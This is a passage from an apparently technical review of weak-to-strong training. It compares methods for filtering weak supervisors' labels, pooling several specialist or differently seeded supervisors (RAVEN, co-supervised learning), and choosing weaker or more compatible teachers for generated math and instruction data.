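### Predicting which labels are right

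If the student can't average out the errors, the trainer can try to remove them beforehand. Burns and colleagues did this by keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70 to 80%. The reason is probably that the filter discarded at least four-fifths of the examples, which does more harm than the remaining errors when most labels are right. Misleading confidence was not the cause, since the supervisor's confidence usually matched the labels' accuracy well.

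Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, replace the supervisor's confidence with a separate predictor of whether each label is right. The predictor is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's last-layer activations, recorded just after the supervisor has answered, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. To train the network, the researchers run the supervisor on questions with known answers and mark each of its answers right or wrong. They then score the supervisor's labels on new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring ones.

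The method can make a supervisor useful even when its labels would otherwise lower the student's accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the supervisor OLMo2 1B was right only 33.4% of the time. Training on randomly chosen labels from it lowered the accuracy of its student, OLMo2 13B, from 65.4% to 54.2%. Training on the same number of filtered labels instead raised the student's accuracy to 78.8%, almost as high as training on correct labels did (80.0%).

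This result may be better than is typical. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the predictor on about 100,000 labelled examples from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions, but it comes with an auxiliary training set of about 100,000, which its creators compiled partly from OpenBookQA and another science benchmark, ARC. If the researchers used that set, the predictor was probably trained on many of the questions it later scored, and on whether the supervisor got them right.

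The predictor's accuracy fits this explanation. On OpenBookQA and ARC, it scored a right label higher than a wrong one at least 99.6% of the time. On SciQ and SocialIQA, which are not known to be part of the auxiliary set, it did so only 69 to 85% of the time. Compared with random selection, filtering improved students by an average of about 3.2 points on OpenBookQA and ARC, and about 1.3 points on the other two. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of how much the method would help on new questions.

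A test on mathematics problems avoids this overlap, and its supervisor, like supervisor B, starts out less accurate than its student. The supervisor, Gemma 3 1B, scored 43.5% and the student, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 45.8%. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's score to 43.0%, 500 filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, and correct labels raised it to 51.7%. Goel and colleagues dropped supervisors that made students worse, but this result suggests that such supervisors can still produce useful labels.

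However, filtering can improve a student's accuracy for reasons other than the supervisor's knowledge. In a chess experiment, Qwen3 14B learned to solve puzzles from Qwen3 0.6B, which found the best move only 6.9% of the time. The student reached 38.1% with random labels and 44.1% with filtered ones. When official solutions replaced the supervisor's moves on the same filtered puzzles, the student reached 43.6%. With official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles, it reached 39.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave no improvement for this student, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the benefit.

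The method needs many correct labels, though not for the questions the student trains on. In chess, the predictor ranked a right label above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled examples, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. The labelled questions must also have a similar format to the student's questions. A predictor trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions scored 56%, little better than chance.

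Choosing how many labels to keep requires more information. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the correct answers to count how many of the supervisor's labels were right, and kept that many, up to 2,000. When this number is unknown, they propose setting the cutoff with a small labelled sample from the new task. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, this procedure kept about 16% of the weak labels and held the error rate below 10%.

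### Selecting labels by agreement

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, built a filter that needs no correct labels beyond those used to train the supervisor. The student first trains on all the weak labels and then answers the same questions. Answers that match the supervisor's become positive examples for a reward model, here a classifier that accepts or rejects labels, and the student's other answers become negative examples. The reward model then filters the supervisor's labels, and the student trains on the accepted labels in a second stage. They tested the method on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking.

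The aim is to find accurate labels that differ from what the student would have produced. Training the student on its own answers made it worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The labels selected by the reward model were more accurate than the full set from either the supervisor or the student. Where the two disagreed, the reward model also kept a higher proportion of the questions that only the supervisor had answered correctly. These labels correct the student's mistakes, so the filter preserved at least some complementary knowledge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%.

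The gain was small for the 7-billion-parameter student, which was already doing well. Students that skipped the first stage and trained only on the selected labels did worse than students that went through both stages, so even the rejected labels had some value. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that strict filtering can discard too much.

Agreement is an imperfect stand-in for correctness, because two models can share a mistake. The counts for A and B show why dissimilarity might help here:

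| | Agrees with the student | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 850 | 82.4% |
| A with 10% flips | 780 | 81.4% |
| Supervisor B | 610 | 88.5% |

B is less accurate than A, but its agreement with the student is better evidence that an answer is right. Adding noise to A lowers its CAPA without producing this benefit. The advantage would probably be smaller in Zhou and colleagues' method, because the student trains on the supervisor's labels, and may learn its mistakes, before the method compares their answers.

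*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* filters weak labels with a trained predictor of whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the student is predicted to answer correctly, its own answer serves as the label. The remaining questions get weak labels, smoothed first so that similar questions receive similar answers. This should prevent many bad corrections, but a student that is confidently wrong would also miss good corrections.

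### Whether filtering changes the choice of supervisor

In principle, even a modest filter could make B a better choice than A. Let the filter keep a share r of the right labels and a share s of the wrong ones, and suppose that the student keeps its own answer wherever the filter removes a label. B then trains the better student when

g/h > 2s/r

Without a filter, r and s are both 1 and the threshold is 2. With the ratio of about 1.5 from Goel and colleagues' results, B is the better supervisor when s is less than three-quarters of r. For example, a filter that keeps 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones would leave A's student at 77.8% but raise B's from 76.7% to 78.7%.

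This calculation assumes that the filter keeps right labels equally often on all questions. Good corrections fall on questions the student gets wrong, which are probably harder than average, and a filter may reject many of them. The chess filter tends to keep easy puzzles, which suggests this happens. It also uses no information about the student, so it can't select labels for correcting the student's mistakes. If a filter kept good corrections no more often than bad ones, the threshold would return to 2.

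Uzunoğlu and colleagues report one direct comparison of supervisors for the same student, Qwen3 8B. The student trained on mathematics problems labelled by three supervisors, one of which was a copy of itself. The table shows the student's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition, which was 18.9% before training.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, correct labels |
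|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The 4B supervisor is less accurate than the student's own copy, but it trains a student that scores half a point higher. This gives little support to the case for dissimilarity, because the advantage is more likely to come from the size of the training set or chance than from the 4B model's answers. The last column has the same order, although no supervisor's answers went into it. The supervisor affected that column only through the number of training problems, which ranged from 416 to 561.

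Filtering also didn't change the ranking of the supervisors, because it added 0.6 or 0.7 points with each of them. In chess, Qwen3 14B still did better after filtering when it learned from the more accurate supervisor, reaching 46.1% with Qwen3 8B and 44.1% with Qwen3 0.6B. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger, more accurate supervisors trained better students, although they made that comparison without the filter.

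So far, filtering has made inaccurate supervisors less harmful and sometimes useful, but these experiments don't show that it can make an inaccurate supervisor better than a more accurate one. They are not a strong test, because the competing supervisors came from the same model family and differed mainly in size. A smaller model may make more mistakes without having any knowledge that the larger one lacks. Li and Cai prove that the errors a student filters out by itself can change which supervisor is best, so a less accurate supervisor could in theory be the better choice.

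### Tests that separate noise from knowledge

The easiest way to test whether random mistakes explain a low CAPA is to have the supervisor label the same questions several times. If it samples its answers at random, some of its mistakes will change from one pass to the next, and a majority vote will remove most of them. For the noisy version of A, voting over three independent passes would raise CAPA from 0.42 to 0.53, and voting over five would raise it to 0.56, almost back to the original 0.57. If CAPA stays low after repeated labelling, this kind of noise can't be the cause.

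Asking a supervisor the same question again doesn't reveal random mistakes that became fixed during its training, because a classifier that always gives its most probable answer will repeat them every time. To detect such mistakes, one can train a second supervisor on the same data with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. Khan and Misri's four models trained on the full data all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but changing the seed altered about 9.5% of the answers. A supervisor could differ from a student on that many questions without having learned anything the student hadn't.

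The useful figure is how many of the first supervisor's good corrections the second repeats. Suppose the second supervisor is another copy of A with its own 10% of flips. Of the first copy's 105 good corrections, 90 come from A's knowledge and 15 from lucky flips. The second copy would repeat about 81 of the 90 but only one or two of the 15, so a good correction that both copies make is unlikely to be a lucky flip.

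A second supervisor will also repeat systematic mistakes, so agreement between supervisors doesn't prove that they are right. Khan and Misri compared their labels with those of a model from another family. The labels differed on 3.5% of test questions. In 16 of the 33 disagreements about named options, the other model chose the option most easily confused with the labelled one. Errors that cluster like this are not random, but we can't tell which model made them without knowing the correct answers.

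Keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agree is also an unreliable filter. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried it on the multiple-choice tasks, it raised the accuracy of OLMo2 13B from 74.7% to 76.7% compared with random selection, but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 86.0% to 85.1%.

The most informative way to test whether B is more than a damaged version of A is to train the same student on A's labels with some flipped at random. Flipping about 13% of them lowers their accuracy to B's. A's CAPA is then 0.38, still well above B's 0, so random damage can't account for all of B's dissimilarity. If training on B's labels also produces a more accurate student than training on the flipped labels, B's labels contain something useful that the flipped ones lack.

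A second control is the perfect answer sheet with 28% of its answers flipped, which matches B's counts but contains no systematic mistakes. If the student does much better with these labels than with B's, it is probably learning B's misconceptions. This control needs correct answers to all the training questions, so it is a research tool that a trainer could not use on a new task. Neither control is enough to choose between the two supervisors, because B's labels might beat A's damaged labels and still lose to A's originals. The experiment therefore also needs a student trained on A's unaltered labels, with final accuracy as the measure.

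## Supervisors trained on different data

The most direct way to give a supervisor knowledge that a student lacks is to train it on different data. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, trained specialists for separate parts of a task. Jeon and colleagues varied their supervisors' random seeds, architectures and training data. In both experiments, the student learned from several supervisors at once, and the researchers made the supervisors differ from one another. Differences among supervisors are distinct from differences between supervisors and the student, because supervisors with different expertise can pool their knowledge to teach even a student that knows nothing.

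### Specialists for parts of a task

Liu and Alahi arrange their supervisors in levels. A generalist at the top trains on the whole task, two specialists at the next level each train on half of it, and lower levels divide it more finely. They divide ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by class. Two specialists cover 500 classes each, four cover 250 each, and eight cover 125 each. They divide DomainNet, which contains pictures in six styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs, by style. Two specialists cover three styles each, and six cover one each.

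The student first trains on the generalist's labels. The method then has to choose a specialist for each image without knowing the right answer, so it uses the student's current answer instead. It picks the specialist that gives this answer the highest probability, and that specialist's top answer becomes the label. The label can differ from the student's answer. For example, a student might recognise a dog but get the breed wrong, and a specialist in dogs could correct it. The student then trains on the new labels, and the method uses its improved answers to choose among the narrower specialists at the next level.

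Two checks then remove suspect labels. Unlike the filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, neither check requires knowing the correct answers. Both use an extra "local" student for each specialist that learns only from that specialist.

Teacher–student consistency drops a label if the local student's answer is too far from the specialist's. The local student has much better pretraining than the specialist, so it may fail to reproduce a label that fits no sensible pattern. Local–global consistency drops a label if the local student's answer is too far from that of the student trained on the whole task. This can catch an image sent to the wrong specialist, since the specialist and its local student may agree on an answer that a student trained on all the classes rates as very unlikely. In the experiments, two models had to agree to within their top three classes.

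The supervisors were simple classifiers built on image features from AlexNet, a 2012 network. Liu and Alahi trained them for only one pass over the data to keep them weak. The student was also a simple classifier, but built on features from DINOv2, a far stronger model. The student trained on 40,000 images for ImageNet and 80,000 for DomainNet.

With eight specialists and both checks, the ImageNet student's PGR was more than 15% higher than that of a student trained on the generalist's labels. The paper is unclear about whether this means 15 points or a relative increase of 15%. If it means points, and the generalist were 40 points below the ceiling, the student would gain six points of accuracy. On DomainNet, six specialists improved PGR by 17% when the labels were single answers and by 14% when they included the specialists' probabilities.

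Specialists improved PGR even without the checks, and adding the checks improved it further with both kinds of label. On DomainNet, going from two specialists to six helped most when the checks were in place.

Jeon and colleagues later ran their own version on ImageNet with seven specialist supervisors and a different student. The student reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for a student with one supervisor, and PGR rose from 61.0% to 69.5%, a relative increase of 14%. But a student with one supervisor reached 68.3% when its training objective included the confidence term of Burns and colleagues, so the specialists were only slightly better than this simpler remedy.

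### Accuracy in the right place

A specialist can be less accurate than a generalist overall and still supply better labels for its own part of the task. Suppose two specialists each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own half of the task and 60% in the other half, which makes them 75% accurate overall. A generalist answers 80% correctly in both halves. The specialists' labels are 90% accurate if every question goes to the specialist for its half, and 75% accurate if questions are assigned at random. They are better than the generalist's as long as more than two-thirds of the questions go to the specialist for their half.

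The student benefits here because its labels contain fewer mistakes. Whether those mistakes resemble its own doesn't come into it.

Liu and Alahi's measurements suggest that this effect was large. When they used the correct answers to send each ImageNet picture to the right specialist, label accuracy rose by more than five points each time the number of specialists doubled. Their actual method, which uses the student's answers instead, achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. Going from one supervisor to eight takes three doublings, so the labels probably became at least ten points more accurate. That alone could explain the student's gain. To isolate the effect of dissimilarity, they needed to compare the specialists' labels with equally accurate labels from a generalist.

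Some of the improvement on ImageNet may not come from expertise either. Sending a picture to the right specialist narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to 125, which makes the task easier. The generalist would also score higher if it could ignore the other 875 classes, but Liu and Alahi's comparison doesn't include a generalist with this advantage. DomainNet is a cleaner test in this respect, because knowing that a picture is a sketch doesn't reveal what it shows.

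The method also reduces the dissimilarity between supervisor and student. It chooses the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's answer, then discards labels that are too far away. The remaining corrections mostly fix near misses, such as one breed of dog mistaken for another. If the student's answer belongs to the wrong group of classes, the ImageNet specialist for that group cannot correct it, because the right class is not among the 125 it covers.

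Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove when specialists can help a student that simply reproduces the mixture of answers in its training data. They build on *Transcendence* (2024), which uses that word for a student that outperforms the best of the experts it learns from. For two experts a and b, let r be an expert's expected score on a question and w the probability that this expert supplies the answer. The student can outperform both experts only if

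average over questions of (r_a − r_b) × (w_a − w_b) > 0

To outperform a, the student needs b to answer mainly where b is better, so the average of w_b × (r_b − r_a) must be positive. To outperform b, it needs the average of w_a × (r_a − r_b) to be positive. Adding the two gives the condition that the average of (w_b − w_a) × (r_b − r_a) must be positive. If the two experts are equally likely to answer any given question, this average is zero, and the student cannot outperform both, however different they are.

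Abreu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with facts about invented people and places. They sorted the facts into 5,000 clusters and simulated experts that each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Even in the loosest setting, an expert left out four-fifths of the facts in clusters it knew nothing about. But if it knew only 1% of the facts, and knew those perfectly, about 95% of what it wrote would be wrong.

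In another test the experts had no special subjects and made independent random errors. A student trained on 100 experts that each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Because the experts' wrong answers were scattered, the most common answer to each question was usually the right one, and the student could learn it.

These results show how much a student can gain when its supervisors differ from each other, but not how much it can gain when they differ from it. GPT-2 had never seen the invented facts, so it had no prior answers for the experts to correct. All of its gains came from the experts' knowledge, whereas much of the gain in weak-to-strong training seems to come from eliciting what the student already knows.

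*EnsemW2S* (2025) pools supervisors at a finer scale. It trains several weak language models in successive rounds and combines their predictions for each token, a short piece of text. The student then learns from the combined predictions, which are again meant to provide better labels than one supervisor could.

### Learning how much weight to give each supervisor

Unlike Liu and Alahi's method, Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, doesn't require a way to divide the task into parts. They designed it for supervisors that have to label data very different from their training data. In their main tests, supervisors trained on wildlife photos from some cameras label photos from other cameras, and supervisors trained on tissue slides from some hospitals label slides from other hospitals. A third dataset contains satellite images from different periods.

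Training on labels from a supervisor that learned from different data can easily fail. Jeon and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on clean photographs to label images damaged by blur, frost or noise. For 11 of the 19 types of damage, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

Unfamiliar data also exposes differences between supervisors that are otherwise hard to see. Jeon and colleagues trained copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random seeds. On familiar data, all scored within about two points of the same accuracy. On wildlife photos from new cameras, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and different copies did best at different locations. Without correct labels for the new photos, a trainer can't tell which copy to use.

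RAVEN labels each example with a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, and the weights add up to 1. The student, a simple classifier built on features from the image model DINO ViT-B/8, trains to match these labels. The weights change during training as well, in whatever direction brings the labels closer to the student's predictions. The quantity that both steps try to reduce is

loss = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₘCₘ

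where wᵢ is the weight of supervisor i, and Cᵢ measures how improbable the student finds that supervisor's answers. With the student held fixed, the loss falls fastest when weight moves to the supervisor with the smallest C. Weight therefore goes to the supervisor that the student already agrees with most.

At the start of training, the student's classifier guesses poorly, so the weights could settle on whichever supervisor happened to make the same mistakes, and the student would then learn to repeat them. RAVEN prevents this with a warm-up phase. For the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, the student sees only examples on which all the supervisors agree, and every supervisor has the same weight. The weights start to change only after this phase, when the student's predictions reflect what the supervisors have in common.

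The table shows what each part of the method adds, averaged over the wildlife photos, tissue slides and satellite images. The supervisors differ only in their seeds.

| Training method | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 46.8% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.8% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights, warm-up | 50.5% |
| Three supervisors, learned weights, no warm-up | 51.4% |
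| RAVEN (learned weights and warm-up) | 52.0% |

Averaging three supervisors with equal weights accounts for more than half of the improvement. RAVEN raised PGR only from about 10% with this average to 16%, which Jeon and colleagues describe as a 55% improvement. Students trained on correct labels scored about 84%.

RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, so it can't use one supervisor for night-time photos and another for daytime ones. Jeon and colleagues tried giving every supervisor a separate weight for each example, which should work better when supervisors have different expertise. Accuracy fell to 50.1%, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning so many weights.

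### Why the most accurate supervisor got the most weight

By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct labels for comparison. Jeon and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between a supervisor's accuracy on the new data and the accuracy of the student it trained.

They then tested how well the student would do if a trainer could identify the most accurate of the three supervisors and use it alone. The student's average accuracy was 51.7%, 0.3 points below RAVEN's. On the wildlife photos, the best supervisor alone did slightly better than RAVEN (53.2% against 52.8%). Choosing the most accurate supervisor thus provided almost all of the benefit.

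This favours accuracy over dissimilarity, but only among supervisors that share an architecture and training data. The learned weights are weaker evidence, because RAVEN measures a supervisor's agreement with a student that has just learned the supervisors' consensus, not the supervisor's accuracy. Jeon and colleagues explain why the best supervisor gets the most weight by assuming that the consensus resembles that supervisor's answers. A supervisor with unusual but valuable knowledge might violate that assumption and receive little weight.

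Suppose two supervisors give identical answers to a set of yes/no questions and are right 70% of the time. A third is right 80% of the time and errs independently of them. All three agree on 62% of the questions, and about 90% of those answers are right. A student that learns well from the agreed questions could give the third supervisor's answer on many of the rest, where that supervisor is right 63% of the time. But when training moves on to all the questions, the identical pair starts with two-thirds of the weight and pulls the student towards its answers, so the final weights could favour either side.

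RAVEN's failures are consistent with this. On the wildlife photos and tissue slides, it sometimes gave the highest weight to a supervisor that was not the best. In those cases, the supervisors' accuracies were more spread out than usual, with an average standard deviation of 9.8 points instead of 7.1 on the wildlife photos and 6.9 instead of 3.4 on the slides. If RAVEN tracked accuracy directly, a wider spread should make the best supervisor easier to find. Perhaps one supervisor was good and the others were poor, so the consensus went against the good one.

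Choosing more accurate supervisors cannot explain all of RAVEN's gains. When the task was to recognise the writer's opinion in product reviews, the supervisors were copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B whose accuracy barely varied (a standard deviation of 0.06 points), so choosing the more accurate one could achieve almost nothing. Yet Qwen2.5 7B reached 70.2% with RAVEN, compared with 67.6% with equal weights and 67.7% with one supervisor. The supervisors' errors may have complemented each other, but the warm-up could also be responsible, since it filters out the reviews on which they disagree. Jeon and colleagues tested the warm-up separately only on images.

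### Seeds, architectures and data compared

Jeon and colleagues repeated the image experiments with more varied supervisors. In one test, they replaced the three copies of AlexNet with AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, which have different architectures but were trained on the same data. In another, they trained copies of AlexNet on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, using five supervisors for the tissue slides and seven for the other datasets. The student was DINO ViT-B/8 throughout.

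Each cell below gives the supervisors' average accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the student trained with RAVEN. Students were more accurate with more supervisors, so only columns with the same number of supervisors can be compared fairly.

| Dataset | 3 seeds | 3 architectures | 5 or 7 seeds | 5 or 7 data sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos | 43.8 → 52.8% | 47.9 → 49.9% | 43.8 → 55.5% | 53.8 → 56.0% |
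| Tissue slides | 66.9 → 73.7% | 59.9 → 63.9% | 66.9 → 73.5% | 67.0 → 71.5% |
| Satellite images | 26.2 → 29.5% | 18.3 → 24.3% | 26.2 → 31.9% | 21.4 → 26.0% |

RAVEN had a higher average accuracy than the other methods in both new tests, which shows that it can work with varied supervisors. But the variety did not clearly help. On every dataset, students learned less from supervisors with three architectures than from supervisors with three seeds. On the tissue slides and satellite images, the new architectures were also seven or eight points less accurate on average, so any advantage from their different errors was too small to make up for their lower accuracy.

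The results on tissue slides come closest to a comparison at equal accuracy. Supervisors with different data sources were as accurate as those with different seeds, but their student scored two points lower. Individual runs varied by about that much, so this is not strong evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. On the satellite images, supervisors with different data sources were nearly five points less accurate, and their student scored almost six points lower.

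The results on wildlife photos are harder to interpret. Supervisors trained on different data sources were on average ten points more accurate than those trained with different seeds, yet the student gained only half a point. This may be partly because RAVEN depends more on the best supervisor than on the average one. With a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the best of the seven supervisors trained with different seeds would typically score about 53%, almost as high as the average supervisor in the other group.

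That can't be the whole explanation, because students with only one of these supervisors also did badly, averaging 48.4%, over five points below the supervisors. Supervisors that had each seen few cameras may have learned mistakes that were easy for students to copy, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The data sources may also have overlapped. In Jeon and colleagues' version of co-supervised learning, one supervisor trains on all the data, and each further level has twice as many supervisors, each trained on half as much data. Three levels would give seven supervisors, the number used here. If the supervisors came from such a hierarchy, some trained on the same examples, and the results are weaker evidence about supervisors trained on fully separate data.

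None of these tests measures how many new correct labels each kind of difference brings. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured something close to this across 82 image models. They compared pairs of models with similar ImageNet accuracy (74% to 78%) and counted the images that only one model in each pair got right. If both models are equally accurate, the second could correct the first on half of these images. The count was lowest when the models differed only in random seed, higher when they differed in training settings, higher still when they differed in architecture or training objective, and highest when they differed in training data.

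Two models can differ greatly and still be almost equally accurate. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 76.5%, and ALIGN, which had trained on a separate and much larger dataset, scored 75.5%. Combining their predictions gave 83.4%, so on at least roughly 7% of the images, ALIGN must have been right where ResNet-50 was wrong. Even CLIP, a model similar to ALIGN that scored only 63.3%, raised the accuracy of another ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%, although CLIP's answers alone would have changed about 13 more right answers to wrong than wrong to right per 100 images.

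However, a combination of two models has both models' predictions for every test image, while a trained student has to answer without its supervisor. The combination usually uses the more confident prediction. When the two models were trained on different data, each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, so the combination accepted many good corrections and rejected many bad ones. The results show that less accurate models can have useful knowledge, but not that a student would learn it from their labels.

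ALIGN and CLIP were trained on more data as well as different data. A trainer who divides one dataset among several supervisors gives each less to learn from. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining models trained on random subsets of a dataset did no better than training one model on all of it. Training a supervisor on a random subset makes it less accurate without exposing it to anything new. Only data of a different kind, such as images from a different source, adds knowledge.

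Changing the random seed is the easiest option but seems to help the least. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for language models that judge other models' answers. Two versions of a Qwen2.5 7B judge trained with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel increased its effective size, as the paper measures it, by only 0.11 judges. Choosing judges from different model families didn't reliably make their errors more independent either.

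These correlations give a rough idea of how much accuracy would be worth giving up for a different model. Suppose a supervisor and a student are each right 75% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.375, the supervisor would make good corrections on 11.7% of questions. With a correlation of 0.24, it would make them on just over 14%, and bad corrections would increase by the same amount. If the student adopts corrections at the rates Goel and colleagues measured, the lower correlation would add about 0.4 points to its accuracy, and one extra point of supervisor accuracy would add nearly as much. Replacing a copy that differs only in its seed with a different model would therefore help only if the new supervisor were at most about one point less accurate, unless its good corrections were easier for the student to learn.

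## Weaker and closer teachers of generated text

How easily a student learns a correction matters more when the supervisor writes a whole solution than when it picks a label. Studies of this kind of training usually call the supervisor a teacher, and several have found that a less accurate teacher can train a better student. The two main explanations are that a cheaper teacher can supply more solutions on the same budget, and that some students learn more from text that resembles their own. Both can hold even if the teacher and student make errors on the same questions, and the second is a reason to choose a teacher similar to the student.

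### More solutions for the same cost

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) compared Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B as supervisors on mathematics problems. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so one solution from the 27B model takes about as much computation as three of the same length from the 9B model. With a low compute budget, the 27B model generated one solution per problem and the 9B model three. With a high budget, they generated 10 and 30. The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned the students on the rest.

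They described the training data with three measures:

- Coverage is the share of problems with at least one right solution.
- Diversity is the average number of different right solutions per problem.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the remaining solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Bansal and colleagues put the 9B model's advantage in coverage at 11 points on the low budget and 6 points on the high one. Its diversity was 86% and 125% higher. These results are for MATH, a set of competition problems, and they imply roughly the following values:

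| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, low budget | 32% | 43% |
| Coverage, high budget | 65% | 71% |
| Diversity, low budget | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Diversity, high budget | 5 | 11 |

The low-budget values are less certain because Bansal and colleagues give the 9B model's coverage with 30 samples as 43% in one place and 70.7% in another. The table lists 43% as the coverage with three samples, which is an assumption.

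The 9B model's false-positive rate was 7 points higher in a manual check of 50 solutions from each model. That is a difference of only three or four solutions, but an automatic check of 500 gave a similar result.

The next table shows how much more accurate students were with the 9B model's solutions than with the 27B model's. The figures are relative, so a rise from 40% to 42% would count as 5%. GSM8K is a set of primary-school problems.

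| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +6.0% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +3.8% | +2.0% | +1.5% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

The last row is the weak-to-strong case, in which the 27B student learned more from the smaller model than from its own solutions. On MATH with the low budget, the gains were about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The MATH test had only 500 problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the 27B supervisor did not do better in any of the twelve comparisons.

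When both supervisors wrote one solution per problem, however, all three students did better with solutions from the 27B model, the more accurate supervisor. This was true even of the 27B student, which was learning from itself.

### Diversity among samples is not dissimilarity

Diversity in this sense describes one supervisor's solutions to the same problem, so it can be calculated without knowing anything about the student. Dissimilarity compares the supervisor's errors with the student's. A copy of the student that writes 30 solutions to every problem can have high diversity even though it has no knowledge that the student lacks. The second row of the table shows such a case, in which Gemma 2 9B learned at least as much from its own solutions as from the larger model's.

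Higher coverage doesn't require different knowledge either, because a weaker supervisor can achieve it by making more attempts. Suppose a strong supervisor has a 40% chance of solving each problem and a weak one has a 20% chance. With three independent attempts at each problem, the weak supervisor solves about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), compared with 40% for the strong supervisor with one attempt.

The two Gemma models also seem to have solved much the same problems. Bansal and colleagues split the high budget between the models, taking five solutions from the 27B model and 15 from the 9B model. The mixture covered 68.8% of the problems, slightly less than the 9B model did alone. In two of the three cases, students trained on the mixture did worse than students trained by the better single supervisor.

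The method depends on checking answers, which prevents most of the harm an inaccurate supervisor can do. With a perfect filter, supervisor B from the constructed example would always beat A. Anyone with such a filter for a yes/no task already knows the correct labels and can train on them directly, but on a mathematics problem the supervisor still adds the working that leads to the known answer.

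The Gemma result reversed without correct answers to check solutions against. More than 65% of each model's solutions were wrong, and students trained on the 27B model's solutions did slightly better. This remained true after a language model screened the solutions, reducing the share of wrong ones to about 25%. Most weak-to-strong training also lacks correct answers.

The result was different for a second pair of supervisors, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Thirty-five solutions from Flash cost as much as one from Pro, and students did better with Flash whether or not the researchers filtered the solutions. But 40 to 48% of the unfiltered solutions were wrong with either model, so Flash was only slightly less accurate than Pro while supplying many more samples. Without filtering, two of the three students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because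 the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

### Scoring supervisors for compatibility

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared supervisors that each wrote one answer to the same 100,000 instructions, so differences in the number of samples can't explain the results. The students were five pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters each. A GPT model compared each trained student's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the scores are average win rates.

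Larger supervisors did not always train better students. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B, each for four of the five students, though most of the Llama differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the largest model was the best supervisor for four students.

Xu and colleagues suggest that small students find some larger models' answers too unfamiliar to learn from. They propose a score, the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR), that combines quality with familiarity:

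CAR = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is the average quality of the supervisor's answers, as rated by a separate reward model. L is the untrained student's average loss on those answers, which is higher when the student assigns them lower probability. The constant β, which Xu and colleagues set to 3, controls how much the loss affects the score. For example, a supervisor with a quality of 20 and a loss of 1 would score 5.0, while one with a quality of 18 and a loss of 0.7 would score 5.8.

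To test the score, Xu and colleagues ranked the supervisors by CAR and compared that ranking with the ranking of the students those supervisors trained. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.889 across the five students. Ranking by quality alone gave 0.871, so familiarity added very little. Xu and colleagues say that CAR still outperforms quality alone with a weaker reward model, but their figures average 0.798 for CAR and 0.804 for quality.

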